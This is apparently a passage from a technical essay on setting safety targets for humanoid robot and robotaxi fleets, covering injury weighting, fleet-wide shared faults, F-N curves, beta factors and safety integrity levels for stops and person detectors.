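Operators who do not want to invent weights can use healthy life-years lost, a measure from health research that covers both injury and death. A death counts as the years the person would otherwise have lived, and an injury counts as its duration multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

Suppose a 40-year-old packer would otherwise live to 80. If she died now, she would lose 40 life-years. A broken wrist with a disability weight of 0.05 for three months equals a loss of about 0.0125 life-years. A lost fingertip with a weight of only 0.005 equals a loss of 0.2 life-years over the rest of her life, 16 times as much as the wrist. These disability weights are invented, but in this example duration alone makes a small permanent loss worse than a larger temporary one.

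Measuring harm in life-years has the drawback of giving less weight to older people's deaths. The death of an 85-year-old who would have lived another six years counts about a seventh as much as the packer's. A home robot maker that used this unit would have a weaker incentive to protect older people, whom a falling robot is most likely to kill.

Money is the other common unit. In the British values used to price the camera, a death costs about 1,740 times as much as a less serious injury, and an injury with a week or more off work costs 35 times as much. If those ratios replaced the weights of 1,000 and 10, the two fleets would score almost the same, at about 280 points each. The ratio of 35 fits days-away cases only loosely, because many last less than a week.

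Compensation payments are a poor substitute for such values. In the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues studied, the average robot-related claim for permanent total disability cost $677,737, while the single death cost $154,863. Weighting by these costs would make a death count less than a quarter as much as a permanent total disability. Insurers pay for treatment and part of the lost wages, and treatment costs end when a worker dies.

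Ranking injuries by claim cost also puts some permanent injuries below temporary ones. In Ohio, the average cost was $23,418 for temporary total disability, such as a broken hand that keeps a worker at home until it heals, and $8,007 for permanent partial disability, such as losing the sight of one eye. A few cases can dominate the averages. Five falls in the construction industry made up about half the cost of all 114 falls.

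### Strict priority for the worst harm

Some people hold that no number of bruises is equivalent to a death. If deaths take strict priority, the operator compares death rates first and considers injuries only if those rates are equal. The toppling fleet would fail this test because it causes deaths more often than human workers do.

Death rates are almost never exactly equal, however, so injuries almost never affect the decision. Suppose a robot fleet caused 0.067 deaths a year, compared with 0.066 for human workers, and injured nobody else. Strict priority would reject the fleet, allowing 46 injuries a year to prevent one death every thousand years.

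A regulator could ignore differences in death rates below some margin, such as 10%, but then a series of slightly more dangerous robot models could each pass by comparison with the last. It seems better to put a fixed ceiling on the death rate and use the weighted score for robots that stay under it. The ceiling keeps the main benefit of strict priority, which is that no number of avoided bruises can justify a fleet that kills people often.

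### Harm that does not heal

Severity and irreversibility often go together, but they are different. A broken leg is severe and may keep a worker at home for months, but it can heal completely. A worker who loses a fingertip is not in danger of dying and may be back at work within two weeks, but the loss is permanent. With weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, both injuries score 10 points as days-away cases.

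Research on car crashes shows how far an injury's severity score can diverge from its long-term consequences. Stigson, Gustafsson and colleagues found in *Differences in Long-Term Medical Consequences Depending on Impact Direction Involving Passenger Cars* that the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) classed most injuries with long-term consequences as minor. Head-on crashes account for almost a third of Swedish car crashes when the study counts deaths and injuries scored AIS 2 or higher, but for less than 10% when it counts injuries with a risk of permanent impairment.

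Whiplash, a neck injury with a low AIS score, probably explains much of this. In a talk on road safety, Linder (2025) said whiplash makes up 50–60% of what insurers pay for permanently impairing injuries. A humanoid at walking pace is unlikely to cause much whiplash, but a target based on AIS scores could miss any lasting injuries the robot does cause.

Permanent injuries are also common enough to measure. *Risk of Permanent Medical Impairment (Rpmi) in Car Crashes* (2015) followed 36,744 injured car occupants and counted an injury as permanent if symptoms remained three years later. About one injury in 12 met that definition. Of the 159 Ohio robot claims with more than a week off work, 76 involved some permanent disability.

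Permanent injuries should get more weight because they last longer and because money can replace lost wages but not a finger. Stigson, Bostrom and Kullgren, in *Health status and quality of life among road users*, found that people with a higher degree of permanent impairment had lost more of their health when surveyed years after the crash. This supports a weight that rises with the degree of impairment, rather than one large weight for all permanent injuries.

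A small scar is permanent, but few people would rather spend a month in intensive care than have one. *Trauma outcomes in nonfatal road traffic accidents*, a Portuguese study of 667 outcomes, rated about 85% of them in the lowest two grades of overall lasting damage, none or minimal. Extra weight for permanence is also a mistake if the operator already counts life-years, because it counts the injury's duration twice.

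Adding a class for permanent injuries changes the comparison with human workers only if the permanent share of injuries differs between robots and workers. If 7% of the fleet's injuries are permanent, as in the Ohio claims, and each counts 100 points, the fleet's score rises from 95 to 221. If 7% of the workers' injuries were permanent too, their score would rise to 546, and the fleet would still do about 60% less harm. If only 2% were, their score would be 339, and the fleet would do about 35% less harm. The 2% is invented, and most of the Ohio claims involved fixed robot arms, so an operator would need to record permanent injuries for both the fleet and the workers.

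The severity of an injury also depends on who is hurt. A robot that nudges a healthy packer may give her a bruise. The same nudge could make an 85-year-old afraid to walk alone, and she might lose her independence and move into a care home as a result. If so, with a disability weight of 0.3 for her remaining six years, the loss is 1.8 life-years, about 140 times that of the broken wrist, though her AIS score would still be 1. Bohman, Stigson and Krafft found that children's permanent injuries from car crashes were mainly to the head and neck, while adults' were spread more widely, and concluded that safety priorities for children need data on children.

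The harm from a home robot's mistake can depend on details that its maker cannot know. A robot that knocks over a bottle of medicine has usually only made a mess. But if the bottle held the last dose of a drug that someone cannot safely miss, or a toddler swallows what spilled, the same movement can cause lasting harm or death. AIS cannot be used to weight these outcomes because it grades physical wounds. The maker can only estimate how often each outcome follows a spill and weight spills by the average severity, or program the robot to leave medicines alone.

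### Who sets the weights

Warg and colleagues concede that setting explicit limits may seem controversial, because it means stating how many people a machine may kill and injure per hour, but they argue that current standards also set such limits, only less openly. They leave society and customers to decide which numbers are acceptable, with the current state of the art as a lower bound.

The operator and the robot's maker should not choose the weights alone, because they can work out which weights favour their robots. The maker of the toppling fleet could score better than its rival just by arguing that a death is worth 500 minor injuries instead of 1,000. A regulator can reduce this problem by fixing the weights before anyone has seen the injury data, and by asking operators to report the count at each severity level so that others can apply their own weights.

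Workers near the robots have the best claim to a say in the weights, since they face the consequences, but they will disagree with each other. A packer who plays the guitar may fear losing a fingertip more than breaking a leg. Doctors know more about how long injuries last and how disabling they are, so a panel could use their estimates and let workers decide how much those outcomes matter.

### Adding up harm to different people

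Weighting a death at 1,000 minor injuries implies that preventing 1,001 minor injuries can justify one death. Many philosophers deny this. T. M. Scanlon imagines that a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and that rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his.

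The objection is weaker when nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. If every packer faces the same small chances of a bruise, a broken wrist and death, the weighted score reflects each packer's own risk. She can sensibly accept a tiny extra risk of death in return for far fewer injuries, much as people accept a small risk of death when they drive to work.

With the tote-moving fleet, though, some people gain and others lose. The total score halves, but each of the 500 remaining workers faces about two and a half times as much harm as before. Their risk of a days-away case also rises.

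Scoring each exposed group separately would keep the replaced workers' gains from hiding that increase, though people in the same group may still face different risks. Warg and colleagues, like Koopman, doubt that anyone would accept a car with a low total death rate if all the dead were children.

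## Failures shared by a whole fleet

The limits discussed so far mostly count harm over a year, and a year's total is the same whether 20 people get hurt on 20 different days or all within one hour. With human workers, this difference rarely matters. When one packer misjudges a lift, the packer in the next aisle is no more likely to misjudge hers. Heatwaves, the Christmas rush and badly written procedures do cause many workers to make mistakes at the same time, but people differ, and some will notice that an instruction is dangerous and ignore it. A human injury rate therefore reflects thousands of small, nearly independent risks.

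A thousand robots running one trained model fail much less independently than a thousand human workers, because a situation that makes one robot fail will probably make the others fail too. An update can introduce a new fault in all of them overnight, and a network outage can cut them all off at once. A warehouse chain might switch every site on the same day to shiny black totes that the model has never seen.

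Suppose two fleets of 1,000 robots each injure an average of 20 people a year. In the first fleet, every injury comes from a separate dropped tote. A day with three injuries happens about once a century, and the worst day in ten years probably has two. In the second fleet, dropped totes injure only 10 people a year, but about once every two years a shared fault makes all the robots fall over within the same hour. If one robot in 25 has somebody within reach, and half of those people get hurt, the fault injures 20 people, ten times as many as on the first fleet's probable worst day in ten years.

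The shared-fault fleet also looks safer than it is in the six years out of ten when no shared fault occurs. In those years it records about 10 injuries, half the steady fleet's total.

### Robotaxi fleets that failed together

Driverless taxis provide the best record of shared faults, because American vehicle makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that a software update introduced in Waymo's cars in August 2025. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified the car as being in the way. All 3,067 driverless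 cars had the fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations over seven weeks and no collisions.

An unfamiliar condition can have the same effect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five Waymos that drove past closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes around San Francisco Bay on 18 May. The notice gives dates for 13 such events over 38 days. If each had happened on a random day in that period, the chance of seven falling on the same day would have been about one in two million.

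On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped where they were in Wuhan, China. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. A commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) says that several cars hit stopped robotaxis from behind, and attributes the outage to a lost connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered an automatic stop. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily (2026).

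The share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet that stopped could be a tenth or closer to a half, because the Los Angeles Times puts the fleet in the hundreds, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier stranding of robotaxis that people attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network, although the cars were on a different street.

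In Wuhan, the cars' safety response created the danger. Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do when its software can't handle a situation, but a hundred cars stopping at once in fast traffic is a new hazard. If a fleet of humanoids lost its connection and each robot responded by cutting its motors, they would all fall over.

One great advantage of a shared model is that the operator can correct every robot at once, whereas no employer could change the behavior of 2,000 packers in a day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

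But a fix can also fail across the whole fleet. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school bus update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was fully installed (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The roadworks problem also continued after its June update. California barred Waymo from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recalls that followed cover all 4,488 driverless Waymos (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

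That makes five Waymo recalls in twelve months, each covering thousands of cars. They are good evidence that shared faults are common in fleets with learned behaviour. But most were for dangerous driving that hurt nobody, so they are weak evidence about harm.

### The beta factor

Engineers have long dealt with shared failures in backup systems. When a machine has two sensors so that one can cover for the other, engineers worry most about a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables both. They measure this risk with the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from causes affecting all the parts.

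Suppose a robot has two detectors for people, and each misses somebody once in 1,000 times. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same person once in a million times. With a beta factor of 5%, one miss in 20 is shared, so both miss about once in 20,000 times. The second detector is still useful, but the robot misses people 50 times as often as it would if the misses were independent.

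For a fleet, the beta factor can describe the share of injuries that come from shared faults. It is zero for the steady fleet and 50% for the shared-fault fleet. If it were 5%, with the total still at 20 injuries a year, the 20-injury day would come every 20 years instead of every two.

Engineers usually estimate beta for hardware using a checklist that gives credit for separation and variety, such as separate wiring or sensors from different makers. A fleet running one model would earn almost no credit, so an operator should start with a high beta and lower it only when the fleet's own record supports that.

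### F-N curves

Regulators of chemical plants and dams worry about rare accidents that kill many people, which an average death rate hides. They use an F-N curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. A limit line on the same plot marks the highest acceptable frequency for each N, and the curve has to stay below it.

HSE gives one point on such a line by regarding an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites.

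Extending HSE's point to smaller accidents requires a slope. With a slope of 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths may happen a tenth as often, so HSE's point implies a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for ten deaths or more. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites has a slope of 2, according to *Flood risk evaluation*, a set of course notes. Its limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for one death or more, and an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. For 50 deaths or more, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's.

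The steeper slope counts one accident with ten deaths as worse than ten accidents with one death each. The Netherlands does not apply this weighting consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis, notes that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences give each death equal weight, however many people die at once. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* finds that regulators' lines differ by a factor of over 100, and questions the merits of the very restrictive Dutch one. A mass accident can do extra damage, for instance by ending the use of robots that prevent injuries elsewhere, but it is hard to see how that could justify a factor of 500.

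To draw the curve for the shared-fault fleet, we also assume that one in 100 of the injuries from falling robots is fatal. Each fault then kills 0.2 people on average. It kills nobody 82% of the time, one person 16% of the time, and two or more people 1.8% of the time. With a fault every two years, an accident with at least two deaths happens about once in 110 years. The table repeats the calculation for larger accidents, and for a fleet ten times the size with ten times as many people around it.

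| Deaths in one accident | 1,000 robots, chance a year | 10,000 robots, chance a year | HSE's point with a slope of 1 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 110 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 3 or more | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10 or more | Negligible | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

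The table starts at two deaths because limits on individual risk are better suited to single deaths. If the British line extended down to one death, the replaced workers' rate of one death in nine years would have exceeded it.

The smaller fleet exceeds the British line at two deaths but meets it at three or more. The larger fleet exceeds it at five. Each worker faces the same risk in both fleets, so a limit on individual risk would not distinguish between them. The calculation probably also underestimates the chances of five or ten deaths, because it assumes the same number of people are near the robots every time. A fault during a shift change could happen with several times as many people nearby.

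### One accident or many

The table counts all deaths from one fault as one accident, even if they happen in different buildings. Whether to count them this way is an open question, and whether the fleet passes depends on the answer. If the 1,000 robots work at 40 sites and each building counts separately, each site has about a 1 in 160,000 chance a year of two deaths in the same building. Every site would then comfortably meet even the Dutch line.

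HSE's texts leave unclear whether a failure shared by a whole fleet counts as a societal risk. HSE assesses the risk from a "single major industrial activity" as a whole, and its examples include a cross-country pipeline, so an activity can be spread over a long distance. But a pipeline normally bursts in one place, whereas a shared fault can cause failures in many. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on sites with major chemical hazards, describes societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Simultaneous robot falls in 40 buildings might fit that description, but a software update that killed one person a month until somebody traced the cause would not.

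Counting all the injuries from one fault as a single accident seems better, because the operator makes one decision to release the update and can make one decision to withdraw it, wherever the injuries happen. Vehicle recalls work this way. For example, Waymo's 12 school bus citations over seven weeks led to a single recall. An operator could count every injury from a fault between its first appearance and its removal, which would also reward finding faults quickly. A slope of 1 is probably enough for such accidents, because no single hospital or town has to cope with all the victims.

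### How correlation shrinks the evidence

Shared faults also make a safety record worth less than its length suggests. Suppose the yearly injury count of each of n robots has variance σ², and any two robots' counts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the fleet's total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average per robot, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average over m fully independent robots would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent robots:

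m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the shared-fault fleet, the correlation ρ is the rate of shared faults times the square of the chance that a falling robot hurts someone, divided by the injuries per robot per year. That is 0.5 × 0.02² ÷ 0.02, or 0.01. This correlation is small, but it applies to all 499,500 pairs of robots in the fleet. The effective number of independent robots is therefore 1,000 ÷ 10.99, or 91, and the fleet's 4 million robot-hours a year provide about as much information as 364,000 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 40,000.

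When robots' failures are correlated, adding more robots to a large fleet provides little extra evidence about its failure rate. At a correlation of 0.01, a fleet of 10,000 counts as 99 independent robots, and no fleet can count as more than 100. An operator that reports 40 million robot-hours from 10,000 identical machines therefore has only slightly better evidence than one with a tenth of the hours.

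The formula matches only the spread of the results, so it is a rough guide when the shared fault is rare. Counting fleet-years works better for those faults. A thousand robots running for a year provide only one fleet-year of evidence about shared faults. If none occur in that year, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three a year on their rate.

### Staged rollouts and caps on fleet size

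An operator can limit the harm from a bad update by giving it to a few robots first. Suppose a new version makes each robot fall once every 1,000 hours. If the whole fleet ran it, it would cause about 77 falls in the first week and injure one or two people. If ten robots ran it for two weeks, there would be a 78% chance of at least one fall but only a 3% chance that anybody got hurt. The operator could then update 100 robots, and after that the whole fleet.

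Staging works less well against faults that need a rare trigger. Waymo's faulty release dates from 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, but the first known school bus event happened on 22 September. Staging also delays repairs. Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November. When a robot is already hurting people, the operator should take the whole fleet off the dangerous task before releasing the repair in stages.

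Staged software updates don't protect against a network failure, which affects robots on old and new software alike. A regulator could instead cap the number of robots that run one model on one network. If a shared fault occurred every two years, the British line at two deaths would allow about 740 such robots, and the Dutch line about 160.

A cap on how many robots run the same model limits the size of the largest accident but doesn't reduce the average number of injuries. A company with 10,000 robots could split them into 14 groups, each with a different model, and still expect the same number of injuries a year. It would also have to prove that 14 models are safe, and models trained on the same data might well share faults. Caps make more sense as a temporary measure, with the regulator raising them as the fleet builds up years without a shared fault.

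Reducing how many robots a fault can topple is more useful, because it prevents injuries as well as limiting the number of people hurt on the worst day. The iFeng commentary describes a draft Chinese standard under which an automated car that loses its connection must cope using its own systems. The equivalent for a humanoid is to put down its tote and kneel without waiting for instructions. If nine robots in ten managed this, a shared fault would injure 2 people instead of 20. The fleet of 1,000 would then have a two-death accident about once in 10,000 years, which meets even the Dutch line. The kneeling routine would have to run separately from the trained model, because otherwise a bad update could disable both.

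## From an injury target to a safety integrity level

Safety functions include emergency stops and routines that make a robot kneel when it loses its connection. An engineer can't design a safety function directly to an injury limit, because makers of sensors, controllers and brakes rate their products by how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the robot moving when it should have stopped. Faults that stop the robot unnecessarily don't count as dangerous.

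### The bands

Engineers express this rate as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFHd. The general standard IEC 61508 sorts it into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 sorts it into performance levels a to e. The last column of the table applies each band to the tote-moving fleet's 4 million robot-hours a year.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Performance level | Failures a year in the fleet |
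|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a | 40 to 400 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 12 to 40 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 4 to 12 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 0.4 to 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 0.04 to 0.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | e (there is no higher level) | 0.004 to 0.04 |

Machinery standards don't use SIL 4, so a machine's stop with a failure rate in the bottom row is rated no higher than SIL 3. Besides a low failure rate, the higher levels usually require two separate channels that check each other, so that one broken part doesn't disable the stop or go unnoticed.

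Level d, the usual requirement for industrial robots, means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and is equivalent to SIL 2 (Brandt, 2023, *The dual aspects of robot safety*). Brandt's article, published by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, stresses that the limit applies to the entire function. If a robot's own stop has 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and the scanner that triggers it has 5 × 10⁻⁷, each is within the limit, but their combined rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ exceeds it.

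### The risk graph

Machine designers usually choose the required level without any injury statistics. A designer using the risk graph in ISO 13849-1 decides whether the injury from a hazard would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it.

| Injury and exposure | Person can avoid it | Person can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|
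| Slight, rare | a | b |
| Slight, frequent | b | c |
| Serious, rare | c | d |
| Serious, frequent | d | e |

Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, applied the graph to a self-driving orchard vehicle that weighs 1.9 tonnes when loaded and travels at up to 3 metres a second. Being crushed by it would cause serious injury, and people were often nearby. During the research project, Bell judged that people could avoid the vehicle because it was fairly slow, the orchard had several escape routes and people would tend to keep their distance, which gave level d. In commercial use, curious and untrained people might walk up to the vehicle with less supervision, so Bell changed the third answer, on avoidance, and the level rose to e.

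Changing one answer cut the permitted failure rate to a tenth, although the vehicle was the same. Bell suggested bringing the safety integrity level back down by keeping people away from the commercial version, which on the graph means moving from frequent to rare exposure.

The tote-moving fleet would probably get the same two answers. A humanoid that falls on someone can cause serious injury, and in a shared aisle people are always close. Trained packers might justify level d, but a lorry driver who comes in for a signature would push it to e. The graph quickly gives a sensible level, but it gives the same level for one robot as for 10,000, and it doesn't show whether the robots are safer than the workers they replace. The alternative machinery standard, IEC 62061, includes a finer method from HSE-funded research, HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*,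 but that method also starts from judgements about the hazard.

### Dividing the target between the stop and the detector

Suppose the operator accepts a tenth of the human days-away rate, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ cases per robot-hour. The fleet may then cause 1.6 cases a year. Dropped totes alone would cause 7, so assume the operator has already routed people around the aisles. Drops then cause about 0.07 cases a year, which leaves nearly the whole target for collisions.

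The robot's learned policy, the trained model that chooses its movements, brings it dangerously close to a person 0.01 times an hour, or 40,000 times a year across the fleet. Without a safety function, one approach in ten would cause a days-away injury, or 4,000 injuries a year, which is 2,500 times the target. The safety function has to reduce injuries to the target by detecting the person and stopping the robot.

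If the stop is broken, the robot will injure somebody after about 1,000 hours on average, or three months of running. It will happen sooner if packers have learned to rely on the robots stopping and walk in front of them. Unless somebody finds the fault first, each dangerous failure ends in an injury, so the stop may fail at most as often as the target allows injuries:

dangerous failures of the stop ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

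This is in the SIL 2 band, but not every SIL 2 stop is good enough. A SIL 2 stop that fails 9 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour would allow 3.6 injuries a year. The operator needs either the stop's actual failure rate from the supplier or a SIL 3 stop.

The same reasoning gives SIL 1 for the net-harm limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and SIL 2 for the harm-to-others limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Level d, which robot engineers adopted without looking at warehouse injuries, is therefore about right for the stricter limit.

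Regular testing may be a cheaper solution where people rarely step in front of the robot. If the operator tests every stop once a day, a fault lasts about five and a half running hours before somebody finds it, and only one failure in 180 leads to an injury. That calculation assumes people keep the same distance from a robot with a broken stop as from any other. If a packer steps in front of it every hour, trusting it to stop, a daily test comes too late. Brown (2000), an engineer at HSE, relates the interval between self-tests to the "process safety time", roughly how long a fault takes to become an accident. In a busy aisle that can be minutes, so the stop has to check itself almost continuously.

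The person detector can also fail while the stop works perfectly. Its allowance depends on how often the robot gets into trouble:

0.01 approaches per hour × 0.1 injuries per approach × chance of a miss ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁷

The detector may therefore miss at most 4 people in 10,000. IEC 61508 has a separate table for safety functions needed less than once a year, where this rate would count as SIL 3. That rating doesn't apply here, though a supplier might quote it, because each robot needs its detector about 40 times a year.

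These limits can't both apply in full, because each alone uses up the whole target. If the operator splits the target evenly, the stop may fail at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour and the detector may miss at most 2 people in 10,000.

An even split probably gives the emergency stop too much of the allowed failure rate. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a stop from Siemens, their employer, with a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which would use less than 2% of the target. Detecting people is much harder than stopping the robot, so the detector should get most of the allowed rate.

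### How good the detector has to be

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can harm people who come too close. It assumes that its high-performance detector finds a person 99% of the time at each step of the model, and the detector gets several chances as somebody approaches. If a warehouse robot missed one person in 100 over an entire approach, the fleet would injure 40 people a year, compared with 16 days-away cases among the workers it replaced.

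Adding a second detector helps less than it seems to, because the two will share some misses. If each misses one person in 100 and the beta factor is 5%, both will miss about 6 people in 10,000, three times the 2 in 10,000 that the target allows for detection. Meeting that limit would require a beta factor of about 1%, which is very hard to justify for two cameras looking at the same worker in a dark jacket.

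Making people easier to detect may work better. Everyone around Bell's orchard vehicle had to wear a high-visibility vest. The reflective strips return such a strong signal to a laser scanner that a brightness threshold can detect them without a trained model. In Bell's tests, the method found everyone wearing a vest within 4 metres and raised no false alarms, although the vehicle covers that distance in 1.3 seconds at top speed. Many warehouses already require vests, so the method would transfer easily. But if one dangerous approach in 1,000 involved a visitor without a vest, those visitors alone would exceed the detector's allowed failure rate.

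### Failures that a SIL leaves out

A PFHd covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut or a cable that breaks. Engineers calculate it from the failure records of the parts. This method doesn't work for design errors, such as programming mistakes, because they are present in every copy from the first day. For these, IEC 61508 sets rules on how to specify, review and test the design. The rules get stricter at higher safety integrity levels but do not produce a failure rate.

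Perception misses happen even though nothing is broken, and the software may match its specification. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that carmakers deal with them under ISO 21448, while ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults. A warehouse robot could have a camera and processor with a SIL 3 hardware failure rate and still overlook one crouching packer in 100. An operator who saw only the hardware rating would have no warning of the 40 injuries a year.

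A learned policy has no accepted route to a SIL rating. It has no parts with a known service life, and reviewers can't trace each of its decisions to a written requirement, as they can with ordinary safety software. An engineer could still measure its error rate, but the policy in this example makes 0.01 dangerous approaches an hour, 1,000 times the limit for the loosest SIL.

BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that existing general standards on functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, and standards committees are working on the problem. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) discusses putting AI inside a safety function, but the certification company Nemko notes that it is guidance with no binding requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial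 intelligence*. Comments on a draft of the third part, also titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC does not appear to have published any part yet.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, doesn't fill the gap for humanoids. BSI notes that it covers industrial robots but not the risks that come from a robot moving around.

### A conventional safety function around the policy

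The usual approach is to leave the policy unrated and put a conventional safety function around it. The policy can then make mistakes, within limits, because a simpler system stops the robot before they hurt anyone. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes this arrangement for cars, with a monitor that detects when the AI has failed and switches the vehicle to a safe state. The safety case then rests mainly on the monitor, and a maker can retrain the policy without repeating the whole assessment, provided the new version does not create dangerous situations more often than the monitor's design allows.

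This already works for some fixed robots. Mantis Robotics (2026) says its fenceless arm, which senses nearby objects and adjusts its speed, has 47 safety functions certified to level d. The claim comes from a press release, but the approach is plausible for a fixed arm.

A humanoid in an aisle is harder to safeguard because its monitor needs to tell people from things. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, triggers when anything interrupts it, so it doesn't need to recognise a person. Wheeled warehouse robots similarly stop whenever an object gets too close. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility, told a trade show in 2025 that this principle doesn't suit humanoids, whose main value is that they touch things. A robot that stops for every nearby object can never pick up a tote. But if the monitor has to distinguish a hand from a tote, it will probably need a trained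 model too, and the operator will again have to deal with perception misses.

Wise also said that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with people without handling the same object (Tech Briefs, 2025). For now, a workable arrangement is to put a light curtain or scanner around an area that people seldom enter. This protects people well but removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid.

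### Stopping a robot that must balance

Even a perfect monitor helps only if the robot has a safe state to switch to. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* lists as an advantage of electric robots that people can power them down more safely and quickly than hydraulic or pneumatic ones. That advantage doesn't extend to a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

Ding and colleagues tried to find where this breaks the safety calculation. They had a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, carry one-inch cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When somebody broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stand still.

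They compared this with the Siemens emergency stop, whose rate is the sum of three parts:

| Part of the emergency stop | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent in the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the demand to stop | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain and stop button, which engineers can rate |
| Deciding to stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller, which engineers can rate |
| Cutting the power with two switches | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless command and balance controller, with no known rate |

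Nobody can calculate a rate for the humanoid's complete stop because the last row is missing a number. The robot's onboard computer is also ordinary commercial hardware, so Ding and colleagues make no SIL claim for the software that receives the command. They did not recalculate the first two rows for their own equipment, but established methods exist for doing so.

Cutting the wireless link in four ways, three times each, brought the robot to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. But after only 12 successes, the true chance of a fall could still be as high as about one in five. The robot was also carrying almost nothing, and a full tote would make stopping harder.

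Stopping can itself make the robot fall. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can push it beyond what its balance controller can correct. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend sizing the safety distance for the worst moment in the stride. They put the longest total response time at about 1.1 seconds, but it rises to nearly 1.3 if the wireless link uses its full allowance. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed engineers assume when placing light curtains, covers 2 metres in that time. If the robot is also walking towards her at 1.2 metres a second, the gap closes by up to 3.6 metres, which is a large clearance to keep in a working warehouse.

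The fleet's budget therefore needs a share for falls. Suppose the robot stops on each of its 0.01 dangerous approaches per hour, and one fall in ten during such a stop injures somebody badly enough to miss work. Taking the allowance for falls out of the stop's share gives:

| Cause of injury | Share of the target per robot-hour | Cases a year | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop fails | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | Lower edge of SIL 2 |
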